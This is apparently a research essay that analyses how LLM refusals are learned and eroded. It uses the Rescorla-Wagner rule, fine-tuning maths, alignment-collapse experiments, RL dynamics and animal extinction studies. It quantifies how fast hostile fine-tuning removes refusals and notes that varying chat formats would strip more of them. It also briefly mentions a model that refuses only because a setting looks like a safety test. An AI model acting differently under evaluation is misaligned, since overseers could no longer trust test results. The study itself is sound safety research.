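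Cross-entropy also changes the shape of the decline. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a refusal weakens fastest at the start. With cross-entropy, the logit falls at close to full speed from the first example, but the probability of refusal barely changes at first. For a refusal trained for 1,000 units, the probability is still 98% after three units of hostile training and 88% after five, then drops to 50% by 7.9. Someone who tested the model after three units would probably conclude that its refusals were robust.

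Cross-entropy also removes the limit on how much refusal strength benign fine-tuning can erode. Suppose a model is trained only on harmful requests until its refusal logit is 6.9, split equally between the harmful content and the shared chat format, and is then fine-tuned to answer 100 distinct benign requests. Under squared error, training stops once the model answers them, with about half the refusal strength intact. Under cross-entropy, the error on the benign requests never disappears, so the weight on the chat format keeps slowly falling. After about 40 units of benign training, the model refuses only half of harmful requests, a level that hostile training reaches in about four. Safety training that had included answered benign requests would slow this decline, since the error on such requests would be small from the start.

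These figures assume that nothing else limits the logit. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would make the logit level off at a finite value again. Even with the changed loss function, the rule still correctly predicts that relearning takes as long as the first learning did, because a single logit that has returned to 0 keeps no trace of its history.

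### Pushing one answer down

The rule represents a response as a single number, which can be lowered without affecting other responses. In a language model, the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so training that makes one reply less likely must make at least one other reply more likely.

Suppose a model gives four possible replies probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one with a step of size 1. Its score falls by 0.99. Each other score rises by the step size times that reply's probability, so the most likely reply gains 0.90 and the second only 0.06. The new probabilities are 95.7%, 2.8%, 1.3% and 0.2%. The second reply has lost more than half its probability even though no training example included it.

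Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training penalizes a reply. They prove for a simple classifier that the penalized reply always loses probability and that the most likely of the other replies always gains it. The rest tend to lose probability when the model is already confident in one reply, and more so when the penalized reply was unlikely to begin with.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of replies, creates these conditions. It aims to make the better reply more probable and the worse one less probable. When Ren and Sutherland ran it on replies collected in advance, every reply they tracked eventually became less probable, including the preferred one. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the token sequence the model already favoured rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Longer fine-tuning before DPO made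 the squeeze worse because it left the model more confident. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot represent this harmful effect of overlearning.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a later paper on models that handle images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected replies to which the model already assigns a low probability. DPO makes smaller updates once a pair is well separated, but often the reduction isn't large enough. As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on the rejected replies as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO, which made the rejected replies less improbable. Before DPO, this model lost to the standard one slightly more often than it won. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its replies 69% of the time and Claude 60%.

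Penalising a harmful reply strengthens refusal if refusal is already the model's most likely alternative. If the most likely alternative is a different harmful reply, that reply becomes more likely instead. Machine unlearning carries the same risk, because many of its methods work by making particular answers less likely.

### Features that change

Everything so far treats similarity as fixed. A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show why it isn't. Let the hidden unit respond to an input **x** with **u**·**x**, and let the output be *v* times that response. The similarity between inputs **x** and **p** is then:

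K = *v*²(**x**·**p**) + (**u**·**x**)(**u**·**p**)

The first term is the rule's count of shared features, rescaled. The second can be large even when the inputs share nothing.

Suppose a request for an insurance summary and a nerve-agent request share no input features, but the hidden unit's activation is 0.5 for the summary and 1 for the nerve-agent request. With the output weight *v* at 1, the model refuses the summary with strength 0.5 and the nerve-agent request with strength 1. One step of training the model to answer the summary request, at a learning rate of 0.1, lowers *v* by 0.025, which reduces refusal of the nerve-agent request by 0.025. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no change in refusal of the nerve-agent request. If the summary's input has a length of 1, the step also reduces the similarity between the two requests from 0.5 to 0.45.

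In a real model, nobody can tell from the text of two requests how much training on one will affect the other, and the effect may change during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the one-step equation to hidden features and relates their drift to the size and direction of the error signal that reaches them.

Ren and Sutherland consider it too strong to assume that the similarity K stays constant while a language model is fine-tuned, so they assume only that the *relative* influence of a training example on other inputs stays roughly stable. When they trained a network on handwritten digits, the absolute values of K changed considerably, but after the first few dozen passes the ranking of which digits influenced which was fairly steady. K required too much compute to calculate for language models, so they tracked a lower bound on it, which was also relatively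 stable. A stable ranking is more useful for predicting which data will do more damage than for predicting how many steps the damage will take.

Some evidence suggests that weights change more simply during training than they could in theory. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single dominant component of the weight change recovers over 99% of the gains in reasoning. This component grows linearly through training, so early checkpoints can be used to predict later ones. The experiments measured reasoning, not refusals, and one theory of how refusals fail holds that the weights follow a curved path.

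### Curvature and the fourth power of time

A model's refusals seem to depend on a small part of its weights. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it would almost always leave that part nearly unchanged. For example, if refusals depended on 100 directions in a model with 1.7 billion weights, a random update would on average have only about one seventeen-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Benign fine-tuning damages refusals anyway, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain how.

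The analysis scores a safety behaviour by the average log-probability that the model gives to the ideal replies, and it assumes that the model is already optimal on this score before fine-tuning. At an optimum the slope is zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the score by an amount proportional to the square of the change. The Fisher information matrix gives the size of this drop in each direction by measuring how sharply the model's output probabilities change when the weights move that way.

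Their explanation requires three conditions, which they together call the Alignment Instability Condition. The first is low-rank sensitivity, meaning that weight changes in a few directions cause nearly all the loss of safety. The second is initial orthogonality, where fine-tuning starts out moving almost at right angles to those directions, so checking the first step reveals no problem. The third is curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss begins to point into the sensitive directions.

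A two-weight example shows the mechanism. Let *b* be a weight that only the benign task uses and *h* a weight that refusals depend on. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −*b* + *bh*. The slope with respect to *h* equals *b*, so at first training moves only *b*, which grows roughly in proportion to time *t*. As *b* grows, *h* falls faster and faster, reaching about −*t*²/2. The damage to refusals is proportional to *h*², and therefore to *t*⁴, so training for twice as long does about sixteen times the damage.

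The general argument follows the same steps. If γ is the strength of the curvature coupling, scaled by the sensitivity of the directions it pushes into, then movement in those directions is at least γ*t*²/2, minus small corrections. The damage is half the square of this movement, so it is at least about γ²*t*⁴/8. Springer and colleagues present this as a lower bound for early training and suggest it explains why safety failures can look sudden. When the first update already points into the sensitive directions, the movement is proportional to *t* and the damage to *t*².

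Early in training, the corrections can be larger than the fourth-power term. Total movement of the weights is proportional to *t*, so an error term in the first theorem that depends on the cube of that movement can be of order *t*³, which exceeds *t*⁴ when *t* is small. Any slight initial overlap also has a larger effect than the curvature at the very beginning. The fourth-power curve is best read as describing an intermediate stage, after the curvature term has overtaken the corrections and before the approximation fails.

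Curvature coupling can occur even without a deep network. Under the delta rule, two benign examples can push a shared weight equally in opposite directions, so it doesn't move at first. If the model fits one example faster, the pushes stop cancelling and the weight begins to drift by an amount proportional to *t*². The rule's prediction that damage is fastest at the start therefore fails whenever the early pushes cancel. Deep networks add a second source of the same effect because their features also change.

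Springer and colleagues tested the theory's first condition, low-rank sensitivity. They computed gradients on 100 safe replies, compressed each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 random dimensions, and used these to estimate the Fisher matrix. Its eigenvalues fell steeply in every layer, as the condition requires.

They then calculated an Overlap Score for each fine-tuned model by compressing the change in each weight matrix in the same way and measuring how much of it lay in the sensitive directions, weighting each direction by its Fisher value. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, training either all the weights or only a LoRA addition. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

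| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | LLaMA, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions picked for gradients like those of harmful data (Alpaca Top 100) | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
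| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trainable, the Overlap Score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the milder ones. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored much like openly harmful data. The exception was Alpaca Top 100, which did about as much damage as the bad advice but had an Overlap Score close to the benign sets'. Springer and colleagues suspect that this was caused by noise from the compression or by the variety of topics in the data.

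The score had no clear relationship with harmfulness in models fine-tuned with LoRA. The proposed explanation is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, so sensitivity measurements made before fine-tuning no longer apply. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, so this seriously limits the score's practical use.

Springer and colleagues conclude that degradation is unavoidable, but in their results the damage depends on the model as well as the data. After LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or maths problems, LLaMA's rating was 1.10, marginally below the untouched model's 1.11. Training on the same maths problems raised Qwen's rating from 1.24 to 3.63.

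The experiments also do not test the fourth-power curve. They compare models at the end of fine-tuning instead of tracking the damage step by step, and the curvature coupling itself required too much computation to measure. The fourth power would appear only if the weights curved into sensitive directions. A high Overlap Score shows that the weights ended up in those directions, but not whether they curved into them or headed there from the first step.

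### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning departs from the rule at an earlier point, in the error itself. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, works through a toy model in which a learner chooses among a few actions and each action has a score that determines its probability. The average update to an action's score is:

learning rate × probability of the action × (reward − average reward)

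The bracket is the prediction error about reward. The factor in front has no counterpart in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, under which an unexpected outcome produces the most learning. Because of this factor, the model learns almost nothing about an action it very rarely takes, however good the reward would have been.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time, and a refusal earns a reward of 1 while an answer earns 0. Training on a written refusal would raise the refusal score by 0.99 times the learning rate. Reinforcement learning would raise it by an average of 0.01 × 0.99 times the learning rate, a hundred times less. In practice, the model samples a few replies at each step, and the update uses the share that are refusals in place of the probability. With eight samples, there is a 92% chance that none is a refusal, and then the refusal score gets no direct update.

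By the same arithmetic, a well-trained refusal resists hostile reinforcement learning. A refusal logit of 6.90 corresponds to answering about one harmful request in a thousand. Hostile written examples bring the logit back to 0 in 7.9 units, because the error is nearly 1 from the start. If the hostile training instead rewards the model for answering, the average push on the logit is −*p*(1 − *p*), and reaching 0 takes about 1,008 units. Overlearning adds little protection against written examples, but it would delay this kind of attack almost in proportion to the length of the overlearning. The protection disappears if the attacker first fine-tunes the model on a few written answers, since the model would then produce answers for the training to reward.

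A reply the model never samples gets no direct update, but it can still change because it shares weights with the replies the model does sample. Rewarding one reply can therefore affect similar ones. Ren and Sutherland did not extend their analysis to reinforcement learning that scores tokens individually. Ren's later thesis covers GRPO, which compares each sampled answer with the average of its group, and finds that penalising bad answers can hold back good ones that share tokens with them. Even so, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) uses the one-step equation to argue that reinforcement learning preserves earlier knowledge better than training on written examples, at least in models that handle images and text.

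Small initial advantages grow because probability multiplies the error. In Geodesic's model, if two actions earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more likely steadily increases its lead. With small batches, a few lucky early samples can determine which one ends up more likely. The delta rule would train both towards the same target.

Geodesic applies this to a model's reasons for acting as well as to its actions. Two patterns of reasoning might produce the same behaviour and earn the same rewards in training, but diverge in new situations. Because the rewards don't favour either pattern, the one that was more common at the start tends to win. For example, a model might refuse a request because it is dangerous or because the setting looks like a safety test, and a grader that sees only the refusal would reward both. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has a similar problem when two cues always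 appear together, but it divides the strength between them by salience. In reinforcement learning, the division depends on what the model was already inclined to do.

A pattern can overcome an initial disadvantage if it is useful on every task, because every task then reinforces it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about how to get reward is rare at first but useful across many training environments, and it comes to dominate if those environments are varied enough. The chat format in the insurance example gains influence the same way, because it is present on every trial.

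## Experiments on animals and people

Rescorla and Wagner wrote their equation to describe animals, so its record with animals is a fair guide to how far to trust it elsewhere. It is good at describing how animals learn but much worse at describing how they lose what they have learned, which is the part relevant to refusals.

### Blocking and other successes

Kamin's blocking experiment used rats that pressed a bar for food. Every so often, a noise came on for three minutes and ended with an electric shock. A frightened rat stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the noise by the total number during the noise and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the noise had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped completely.

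One group of rats had 16 trials with the noise, then 8 in which the noise and a light came on together before the same shock. When Kamin tested the light alone, this group's ratio was 0.45, close to the 0.44 of rats that had only ever had the noise. Rats that had only the 8 combined trials scored 0.05, so they were very frightened of the light. As the rule predicts, the first group had learned next to nothing about the light. When Kamin made the shock stronger as he added the light, there was an error again, and the rats did learn to fear the light.

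Two findings count against the rival explanation that blocking occurs because animals learn to ignore a cue that adds no new information. First, blocking appears after a single combined trial, but animals would need at least one trial with the light to learn that it adds nothing. Second, in an eyeblink experiment, rabbits learned about a previously blocked light as fast as rabbits for which it had not been blocked.

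Overexpectation is a more demanding test of the rule, which predicts that a response will weaken even though the animal still receives food. Lattal and Nakajima found this weakening in rats. Superconditioning, in which an accompanying inhibitor increases learning about a cue, occurs in rats as well as in Rescorla's pigeons, according to Technology Networks' *Robert Rescorla*.

The error is negative in extinction, so accompanying cues should have the opposite effects there. *An appetitive conditioned stimulus enhances fear acquisition and impairs fear extinction* reports that experiments on fear have found these opposite effects. It also reports that a cue for food, which works against fear much as an inhibitor does, made fear easier to establish and harder to extinguish.

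### Extinguished responses come back

In its simplest form, with no cue for the surroundings, the rule predicts that extinction erases what the animal learned. In *The computational nature of memory modification*, Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) call this the main weakness of the rule and many similar models, and say psychologists widely accept that the prediction is wrong.

Extinguished fear can return with the passage of time alone. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* summarises an experiment by Quirk in which rats learned to fear a cue and then lost the fear in the same box. They then spent 0 to 14 days in their home cages, and the longer the delay, the more fear they showed at the next test. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery, and people show it too. In *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, Anderson,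 Wang and colleagues (2026) cover 242 studies, most of which waited about 24 hours between extinction and test. They could not estimate the average size of the effect, partly because nearly every study had added its own manipulation.

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response after a change of place. Bouton and Bolles published the basic design in 1979. Rats learned to fear a cue in one box, met the cue without shocks in a second box (extinction), and feared it again when they met it back in the first. Fear also returns in a third box where the rats have never had a shock, so renewal does not require a return to the first box. In one of Bouton's later experiments, the boxes differed in such ordinary features as smell, wall decoration, the spacing of the floor bars and the position of the levers and food cups. Renewal is weakest, and sometimes absent, when training and extinction take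 place in the same box and the test takes place in another.

Rescorla and Heth showed in 1975 that a few shocks without the cue can bring back an extinguished fear. This effect, called reinstatement, is stronger when the animal receives the shocks in the place where it will be tested. Rescorla later found that responses weakened by overexpectation also recover with time and in a different place.

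The evidence on relearning is more mixed. Napier, Macrae and Kehoe found that rabbits relearned an extinguished eyelid response much faster than they had first learned it, but Bouton found that rats could be unusually slow to relearn a fear after extensive extinction. Fast relearning is the smaller problem for the rule, because some associative strength may remain below the threshold for a response, but this cannot explain slow relearning.

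If language models behaved like rats, a model trained on hostile examples to stop refusing in one chat format would refuse again in another (renewal). A few new refusals on other topics might also bring back the old ones (reinstatement). Spontaneous recovery has no obvious counterpart, because a model's weights do not change in storage.

*Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* weighs four possible causes of extinction. An animal might notice that the rate of reward has changed, find the new conditions unlike those of training, learn to suppress the response, or register that an expected outcome did not occur. The evidence best supports the second and fourth. The fourth is the rule's prediction error, so the rule explains part of extinction. But the review adds that extinction also involves inhibitory learning that depends on context, which the models available at the time did not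 handle well.

The review also discusses a "second-association rule", under which the second thing an animal learns about a cue depends more on context than the first. A model learns to refuse only after pretraining has taught it to continue any text it is given. If the pattern carried over, refusing would depend more on context than complying and generalise less well, which would be a problem for AI safety.

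### A cue's history

*Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* reviews the rule's successes and failures and relates the failures to the rule's assumptions. One assumption is path independence, which means that only a cue's present strength matters, not how the cue reached that strength.

Pre-exposure is a clear counterexample to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. An animal that has heard a tone many times with nothing following it is slower to learn that the tone now signals a shock than it would be with a new tone. Under the rule, the early trials produce no error and change nothing, so the animal should learn about both tones equally fast.

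The rule also wrongly predicts when inhibitors lose their strength. Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla trained one cue to signal shock and two others, X and Y, to signal its absence. They then presented X repeatedly on its own. Under the rule, X should have lost its negative strength, but afterwards X and Y reduced fear of the first cue equally. Hendersen found that an inhibitor suppressed fear less after 35 days than after one day, while fear of the original cue held steady. The rule doesn't predict this loss, because it changes a cue's strength only when the cue is presented.

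Psychologists nevertheless kept using the rule. *Theories of Associative Learning* counts more than 330 citations of the 1972 paper between 1981 and 1985 and more than 480 between 1995 and 1999. Miller, Barnet and Grahame thought the rule's influence had been good for the field but objected to judging other models by whether they reproduced its predictions.

### Longer training

The rule predicts that training past mastery does almost nothing to slow later loss. This prediction fits the results of animal experiments rather better than the rule's prediction about erasure does.

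The most direct support comes from mice that poked their noses into a food hopper when a cue signaled food. Gallistel and Papachristos (2020), in *Number and time in acquisition, extinction and recovery*, varied the number of training sessions, the trials per session, the gaps between sessions and the number of days the training covered, each by factors of four. None of these changed how many trials extinction took or how much the mice responded during it. The extra training trials did have an effect, since mice that received more of them responded faster by the end of training.

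The mice had four more trials 21 days later. The number of original training trials still made no difference, but mice whose training had stretched over more days now showed more recovery, regardless of how many sessions those days contained. The rule has no term for days, so it cannot predict this. A developer's nearest equivalent would be to scatter refusal examples throughout fine-tuning instead of putting them in one block. The comparison is loose because training steps are a model's only measure of time.

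The results in rats are more confusing. Overtraining ordinarily adds sessions and time in the box as well as trials. In *Isolated effects of number of acquisition trials on extinction*, Gottlieb and Prince (2012) held sessions and total time constant and changed only the number of trials per session. In their first experiment, rats with 32 trials per session responded more during extinction than rats with one or two, but less than rats with four. In the second, rats with two trials per session showed more spontaneous recovery than rats with 32. These results resemble the overtraining extinction effect, an old and puzzling finding that extra training can make a response disappear sooner.

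Whether more training slows extinction also depends on how the comparison is made. *Isolated effects of number of acquisition trials on extinction* reports that more trials sometimes led to faster extinction when different rats received different amounts of training. When the same rat had more trials with one cue than with another, the cue with more trials extinguished more slowly. One possible reason is that extra trials change the whole session for a rat, making the start of extinction easier to notice. Comparing cues within one rat removes that difference.

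Extra training can also have effects that appear only after extinction. In *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization* (2011), rats learned to press a lever for food delivered at irregular intervals. Those with more training showed stronger renewal after extinction, both in the original box and in a new one. This is instrumental learning, which is arguably closer to refusing than a mouse's anticipation of food is. If the result carried over to AI models, longer safety training might show no benefit when refusals are tested straight after hostile fine-tuning, but show one when they are tested in a different chat format.

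### Intermittent reward

If food follows a cue on only some trials, the response often lasts longer once the food stops altogether. Hilton, a student of Kamin's, found the same effect with fear in *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response* (1967). Rats shocked on only some trials stayed afraid longer than rats shocked on every trial. A large block of trials without shocks early in the training made the effect stronger.

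The rule predicts the reverse. Suppose food follows a cue on half the trials, in random order and with the same learning rate throughout. The cue's strength then fluctuates around 0.5, compared with 1 for a cue that food always follows. At a rate of 0.1, extinction takes 22 trials to bring a strength of 1 below 0.1, but only 16 from 0.5. Using different learning rates for trials with and without food would not correct the prediction, because it could move the cue's average strength closer to 1 but never above it.

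A common explanation is that animals trained with intermittent reward take longer to notice that anything has changed, because they are used to trials without food. Consistent with this, *The partial reinforcement extinction effect* (Chan and Harris, 2019) found that the proportion of rewarded trials predicted how many trials extinction took.

But the proportion itself may not be the cause. *The partial reinforcement extinction effect depends on learning* (2019) reports an experiment in which rats received cue A on some trials and A together with X on others. When food followed A only intermittently but always followed the pair, the rats were equally persistent with both. When food followed the pair only intermittently, the persistence did not spread to A alone. The rats apparently learned something specific on the trials without food, and this learning carried over wherever the relevant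 cue was present.

The effect also does not always appear. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, mice went through 14 sessions of extinction with cues that had previously led to reward either every time or half the time. Extinction did not differ between the two kinds of cue. Other cues continued to bring rewards during those sessions, which may have made it harder for the mice to notice that either kind had stopped doing so.

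A developer could not easily copy intermittent reward. The direct counterpart would be to train a model to answer some of the harmful requests it should refuse. The rule predicts that this would weaken refusal, and for a network that prediction might well be right.

### Surroundings as a safety signal

The usual repair adds a cue for the surroundings, whose negative strength after extinction explains renewal. The same cue explains reinstatement, because extra shocks cancel the box's negative strength or turn it positive, and the effect occurs only in the box where the shocks happen. Paskewitz and colleagues simulated both renewal and reinstatement with little more than the original equation.

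Other findings required more machinery:

| Finding | What Paskewitz and colleagues added |
|---|---|
| Renewal and reinstatement | A cue for the surroundings |
| Renewal specific to a pairing of cue and place | Extra features for combinations of cues |
| Spontaneous recovery | Gradual decay of negative strengths only |
| Inhibitors that survive presentation alone | Predictions that cannot fall below zero |
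| Slow learning after pre-exposure | A learning rate that falls as a cue becomes familiar |
| Less recovery after gradual extinction | Competition between cues for attention |

In the simulations of spontaneous recovery, only negative strengths decay, losing 0.2% of their size at each time step. In the earlier example of the dog, the bell is at 0.5 and the room at −0.5 after extinction. After 1,000 steps the room is at about −0.07, and the total has risen to 0.43 without new training. Hendersen's finding that inhibitors fade gives the decay assumption some independent support.

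If recovery happens because the room's inhibition fades, there should be less recovery in a different room, where that inhibition was never acting. As far as Paskewitz and colleagues knew, nobody had tested this prediction.

The repair has gaps. When an animal's responses to two cues are extinguished at different times, the response extinguished earlier recovers more in a later test of both. The room's inhibition affects both cues equally, so its decay cannot explain this difference. The features for combinations of cues also imply that fear should depend on where the animal learned it and that extinction should be faster after a change of place, but the evidence for both is mixed. Paskewitz and colleagues chose the parameters by hand and tried to reproduce only which group responded more, not by how much. That is a fairly lenient standard for a model that adds a new mechanism for almost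 every row of the table.

The account is most useful for explaining how to make extinction last. Extinction in three different boxes leaves less renewal than extinction in one, because each move removes the protection that the previous box had built up. Extra shocks during extinction also reduce renewal, because they stop the box from becoming a safety signal. The account implies that, in hostile fine-tuning, an attacker who varied the chat format would remove more of a model's refusals than one who used a single template.

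### Hidden causes

Gershman and colleagues propose a different model, in which an animal attributes its experience to hidden causes, which are situations that produce particular combinations of cues and outcomes. The animal keeps a separate set of associative strengths for each cause and updates them with the delta rule. If everything appears to come from a single cause, the model is almost identical to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. But when shocks suddenly stop, the animal may infer a new cause and start a new set of strengths. Extinction then leaves the original set almost unchanged.

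On each trial, the model calculates the probability of each cause, given the cues and the outcome. It then changes each cause's strengths in proportion to that probability. Before the trial's evidence is included, the model assigns higher probability to having few causes and to causes that were active recently. Each past trial adds weight to its cause in inverse proportion to the time since that trial.

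That last assumption produces spontaneous recovery. If we treat training and extinction as single events a day apart and ignore the chance of a new cause, then one hour after extinction, the extinction cause has a weight of 1 and the training cause, from 25 hours ago, has a weight of 1/25. The animal gives the extinction cause a probability of 96%. After 30 days, the events are 720 and 744 hours old, and that probability has dropped to 51%. The animal now expects a shock nearly half the time, although none of its associations have changed.

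An animal is more likely to infer a new cause when the change is abrupt. Gradual extinction, in which shocks become rarer instead of stopping at once, should therefore modify the old memory instead of starting a new one. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports results consistent with this, and uses the same idea to explain why responses last longer after intermittent reward, since extinction then looks more like training. Later experiments with rats, using shocks that became weaker each day, also found less return of fear. But the advantage reversed when extinction took place in a different box from training or began three weeks after training. The change of place or time may have made the rats treat extinction as a new situation.

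The human evidence on gradual extinction is weaker. In *The effect of gradual extinction training*, people who had ordinary extinction showed renewal in their ratings of how likely a shock was, but not in their skin responses. The skin responses therefore could not show whether the gradual procedure reduces renewal.

Two groups of researchers had reported that presenting the cue once, between ten minutes and an hour before extinction, reduced the later return of fear in rats and in people. Gershman and colleagues designed their model largely to explain this result. The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't explain it, because the single presentation is itself an extinction trial. In the hidden-cause model, the presentation leads the animal to infer that the original cause is active again, so the extinction that follows changes the original strengths.

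That result is disputed. Chan, Leung and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of recent exposure to a conditioned stimulus on extinction*, ran six experiments and found instead that an early presentation of the cue *increased* renewal and reinstatement. The increase did not appear when the early presentation and the extinction took place in different contexts. A model built to explain the reduction may explain an effect that occurs only under particular conditions.

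Ordinary fine-tuning has no step that determines whether to store new training in a separate set of weights. LoRA comes closest because it keeps the new training in a separate addition, and removing that addition restores the original refusals exactly. But with LoRA a person decides to keep the new training separate, whereas Gershman and colleagues propose that the animal makes this decision itself.

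### Extinguishing two cues at once

Two trained cues presented together without the outcome produce up to twice the error of either cue alone, so the rule predicts more extinction. Some researchers call this procedure super-extinction. Rescorla found that it left rats responding less to the target cue than extinguishing that cue alone did. Deepened extinction is a variation that extinguishes the target alone first and adds the second cue later.

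Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025), in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, compared both procedures with ordinary extinction in an online game. Students watched an alien eat various foods and predicted whether it would become happy, become sad or stay the same. After 144 training trials, the background picture changed and the target food stopped having its effect. The ordinary-extinction group saw the target alone 16 times, the deepened-extinction group saw it 8 times alone and 8 times with a second trained food, and the super-extinction group saw both foods together all 16 times. A final trial showed the target alone on a third background. The analysis covered the 174 of 207 students who had learned the original effect.

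The super-extinction group stopped predicting the old outcome sooner, with the clearest difference on the fourth trial. By the last extinction trial, only two people in the experiment still predicted it. On the new background, however, the prediction returned in all three groups, most strongly after super-extinction. Deepened extinction was no better than ordinary extinction.

This is a serious problem for the simple rule, which predicted far less recovery than the students showed. It also casts doubt on the idea that the background acts as a safety signal. Before the final trial, Brudan and colleagues showed a different food, still a reliable predictor of the same outcome, on the extinction background. If that background had become inhibitory, people should have been reluctant to predict the outcome, and the most reluctant should have shown the most recovery later. The small difference they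 found was in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant.

A model by John Pearce fitted the choices best. It was the best fit for 107 students, compared with 40 for the Rescorla-Wagner rule with added features for combinations of cues and 27 for the simple Rescorla-Wagner rule. Pearce's model attaches strength to whole patterns instead of individual cues, and a new pattern gets strength from old ones according to how similar they are. With a standard setting for similarity, the target on a new background gets a quarter of the inhibition attached to "target on the extinction background", but only a sixth of the inhibition attached to "target and second food on the extinction background". The super-extinction group had only the second kind, so less of its extinction carried over to the test.

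Part of the recovery may have occurred because the super-extinction group had never seen the target alone during extinction, which made the final trial a bigger change for them than for the others. Among other studies of people, two found that deepened extinction reduced the recovery of skin responses to cues for an unpleasant outcome, while several found that a second trained cue made extinction less complete.

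Most of these students seemed to generalise from whole patterns. If language models do the same, hostile examples that combined several kinds of harm would not do the extra damage that the simple rule predicts. They would suppress refusals quickly but leave more of the model's tendency to refuse each separate harm intact.

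## Conditioning experiments run on neural networks

A language model can learn from its prompt or through training that changes its weights. If a prompt explains that "zorp" means "river", the model can use the word correctly for the rest of that conversation but not in the next one, because its weights haven't changed. Safety training and fine-tuning change the weights, so their effects last. Researchers have run conditioning experiments on both kinds of learning. The exact match with the Rescorla-Wagner rule occurs in learning from a prompt, whereas trained refusals depend on the weights.

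### Attention as a memory

Language models use attention layers to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called the key, the value and the query. The key works like a label, and the value is the content filed under it. The layer compares a new token's query with the earlier keys and returns a blend of the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. Standard attention, or softmax attention, keeps every earlier key and value. Linear attention saves memory by adding them all into a single fixed-size table, S.

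The simplest kind of linear attention adds each new pair in full, even if the table already returns the right value for that key. DeltaNet looks up what the table returns for the new key **k**, compares it with the new value **v**, and writes only the difference:

S ← S + β **k**ᵀ(**v** − **k**S)

(The ᵀ turns the key from a row into a column, so the product is a table.) Each term in this update matches one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The key lists the cues present, the value is the outcome, S holds the associative strengths, and **k**S is the cues' combined prediction. The writing rate β replaces αβ. Since a value is a list of numbers, S holds a separate set of strengths for each number.

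Qiao, who proves the identity, tested the update rule alone on hand-made cues and then tested small trained models. The models had one or two attention layers and little else. They learned to recall which outcome had accompanied which cue in lists of 4 to 16 pairs, and their training included no conditioning procedures. The table gives the results for one-layer models.

| Test | DeltaNet rule alone | Trained DeltaNet | Trained softmax attention | Trained simple linear attention |
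|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 0.942 | 0.259 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| Extinction: response lost | 97% | 13.9% | 94.2% | 0.3% |
| Re-pairing: original association kept | 5.8% | 6.5% | 67.6% | 68.9% |

The blocking figure of 0.942 is the rule's prediction for eight trials at a learning rate of 0.3. The trained models' figures are on a different scale because they come from a test that presents the blocked cue together with a cue for a different outcome and measures how far the other cue dominates. A more direct measure gave only 0.084 for trained DeltaNet, against 0.002 for simple linear attention.

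Qiao found that the rule predicts blocking of about 0.96 at the writing rates the models had learned, but blocking drops to 0.47 inside the attention layer. Most of this drop occurs because trained DeltaNet scales every key to the same length, so the key for two cues together is not the sum of their separate keys. The later stages of the network and the scoring method reduce blocking further, to 0.08. The rule more accurately predicts how blocking grows with training. One trial with the first cue produced 66% of the blocking that four trials did, and two trials produced 90%, compared with predictions of 70% and 91%.

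The extinction results fit the Rescorla-Wagner rule less well. Trained DeltaNet lost 13.9% of its response over eight trials without the outcome, but it also lost 9.3% when Qiao replaced those trials with unrelated pairs, so only about a third of the loss seems due to extinction. Softmax attention has no error-correcting update, yet it lost 94.2% when cues were made of a few separate features. Softmax models trained and tested on cues that used every feature lost only 3% to 5%. The amount of extinction therefore doesn't reliably show whether a network follows the rule.

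Qiao paired a cue with one outcome five times and then with a different outcome five times. This re-pairing is closer to hostile fine-tuning than extinction is, because hostile fine-tuning replaces a refusal with an answer rather than with silence. Trained DeltaNet kept almost nothing of the first association, as the rule predicts, while the other models kept about two thirds. The results may differ from those for extinction because Qiao trained the models to match the direction of the correct output but not its size. A new outcome changes the direction, while removing the outcome mainly changes the size.

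### Why stored tokens permit renewal

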